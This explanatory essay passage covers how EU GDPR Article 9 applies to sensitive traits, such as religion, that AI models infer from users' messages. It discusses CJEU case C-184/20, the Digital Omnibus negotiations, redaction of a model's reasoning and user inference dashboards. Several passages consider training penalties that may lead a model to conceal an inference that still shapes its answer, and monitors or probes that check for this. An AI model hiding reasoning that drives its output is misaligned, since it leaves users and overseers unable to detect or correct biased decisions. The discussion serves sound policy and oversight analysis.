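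In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that Article 9 covers data that reveal sexual orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that led to the online publication of officials' interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. As the law firm Wiggin explains, the name wasn't inherently sensitive, but readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

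On this reading, the request for a meal plan may already be sensitive data, because a reader can infer the user's religion from the meal hours. Keeping the word "Ramadan" out of the model's reasoning doesn't change the request. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, another law firm's analysis, warns that deleting sensitive categories from a database may not be enough. Companies also need to check for proxies and inferences, which may be particularly hard to eliminate in machine learning systems. Lending programs that leave out religion have the same problem.

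It is hard to decide which messages to treat as sensitive data. If every message that allows a sensitive inference counts, chatbots process sensitive data constantly. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help writing an email to request sick leave, from which a model can infer something about her health.

In November 2025, a leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, proposed a much narrower definition of sensitive data. According to PYMNTS, only data that "directly reveals" a trait would have received enhanced protection, and deductions were explicitly excluded. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives "I am Muslim" as an example of a statement that would have remained protected. The fasting user never says this, so the user's meal hours would have lost their enhanced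 protection.

The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal on 19 November (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the EU's data protection board was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

As of early December 2026, the GDPR's existing definition of personal data is still in force. The governments of the EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps that definition and allows some use of sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament should settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,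 2026), and negotiations on a final text can't start before then. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (GDPR-OMNIBUS, *Data Privacy Ranking*).

The most disputed part of the governments' position would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data in general for AI. The privacy campaigners at noyb object to this presumption in *AI* (2026). A legitimate interest doesn't by itself lift Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data, so a company would still need one of that article's exceptions.

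### Whether an unwritten inference counts

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether computing a model's activations can count as processing data about someone's religion. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, automated or not, which easily covers computing activations from a user's messages. If those activations represent the user as Muslim and the menu depends on this, it seems odd to say the system processed only meal times. The ruling in C-184/20 also depended on what the data could reveal, not on whether anyone had written down the conclusion.

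A developer could reply that activations are temporary numbers that nobody reads, and that even a successful probe may only be detecting the user's words. On this view, the company processes the request, but there is no separate data about the user's religion until the model writes it or makes a decision based on it. This defence would be stronger if the model left the inference unused than if it concealed an inference that affected its answer.

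The closest official text is the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April. It proposes an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI, limited to "incidental and residual" processing of sensitive data that the company didn't initially intend. Such an exception would be unnecessary if Article 9 never covered unintended processing inside an AI system. This somewhat supports the broader view, although the note doesn't discuss activations.

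EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that the Commission's original version of this exception would weaken protection for explicit and inferred sensitive data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized a later compromise for doing too little, because it moved much of the reform out of the binding text and into explanatory passages and regulators' guidance. If the final law takes that form, data protection authorities may well be the first to decide how it applies to activations.

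If a developer relied on the exception, a reasoning penalty might qualify as a safeguard, but it would also show that the developer knew the model was inferring religion. If the grader rewarded menus that suit the user's religion, the developer could hardly call the processing incidental.

Training a model not to state sensitive inferences also affects users' rights under the GDPR to see and correct their data. If a stored chain of thought mentions a user's religion, the user could request it and dispute the inference. Activations normally disappear after the answer, so an inference that exists only in them would leave nothing to request.

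### Redacting the reasoning

A developer concerned mainly with what the model writes about users could avoid penalizing its reasoning and remove sensitive lines before showing or storing it. If no reward depends on the redacted text, training doesn't teach the model to hide anything. A monitor can also read the reasoning before it is redacted and check whether a guess about the user's religion explains the menu.

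Redaction doesn't stop the model from making or using the inference, and it may not hide it either. *Beyond PII* tested Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal information in users' messages. In the comments where Rescriber found something, placeholders prevented the inference 24% of the time and more general wording 12%. For example, Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", and ChatGPT could still infer that the writer was married. When ChatGPT was told which attribute to hide, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 28% for participants.

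Rescriber was designed for explicit identifiers, and these tests used comments rather than reasoning. An explicit guess such as "Probably Ramadan" is easier to find than an indirect clue, but a redactor would also have to remove any later line that rules out pork.

The developer also has to decide whether to keep the original. Keeping it lets investigators look into complaints about biased answers, but creates a store of sensitive inferences that could leak. Deleting it prevents such a leak, but leaves investigators with only the edited version.

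### Showing users their profile

Monteiro and colleagues instead propose showing users each inference with the messages that led to it. Users could then correct or withdraw the inference, limit its use, let it expire, or decide which outside companies receive it. This addresses wrong guesses and unwelcome uses.

It would help the dietitian who requests the meal plan for a patient, since she could tell the system that the religion isn't hers. Some participants had experienced this kind of mistake. One had pasted in a job description, and the software treated a detail in it as a fact about the participant.

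The main objection is that the profile may not match what the model infers. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that their software shows what a system could infer from the chats, not how commercial models represent users internally. A user might delete "Muslim" from the profile and still get a menu without pork. The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built from probes is closer to the model's internal state, but it depends on how well the probes work. Comparing menus before and after the deletion would test either design.

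A profile also stores the sensitive inferences that a reasoning penalty is meant to keep out of the record. A list of someone's probable illnesses and religion would be more useful to a thief or an abusive partner than remarks scattered through old reasoning. Users would have to keep checking the profile, and many probably wouldn't.

The model can avoid the list by asking the user during the conversation. If it asks whether the meals are for Ramadan, the user can correct a wrong guess before it changes the menu. But the model has to put its guess into words to ask, and a model that has learned never to mention religion in its reasoning may also become less likely to ask about it.
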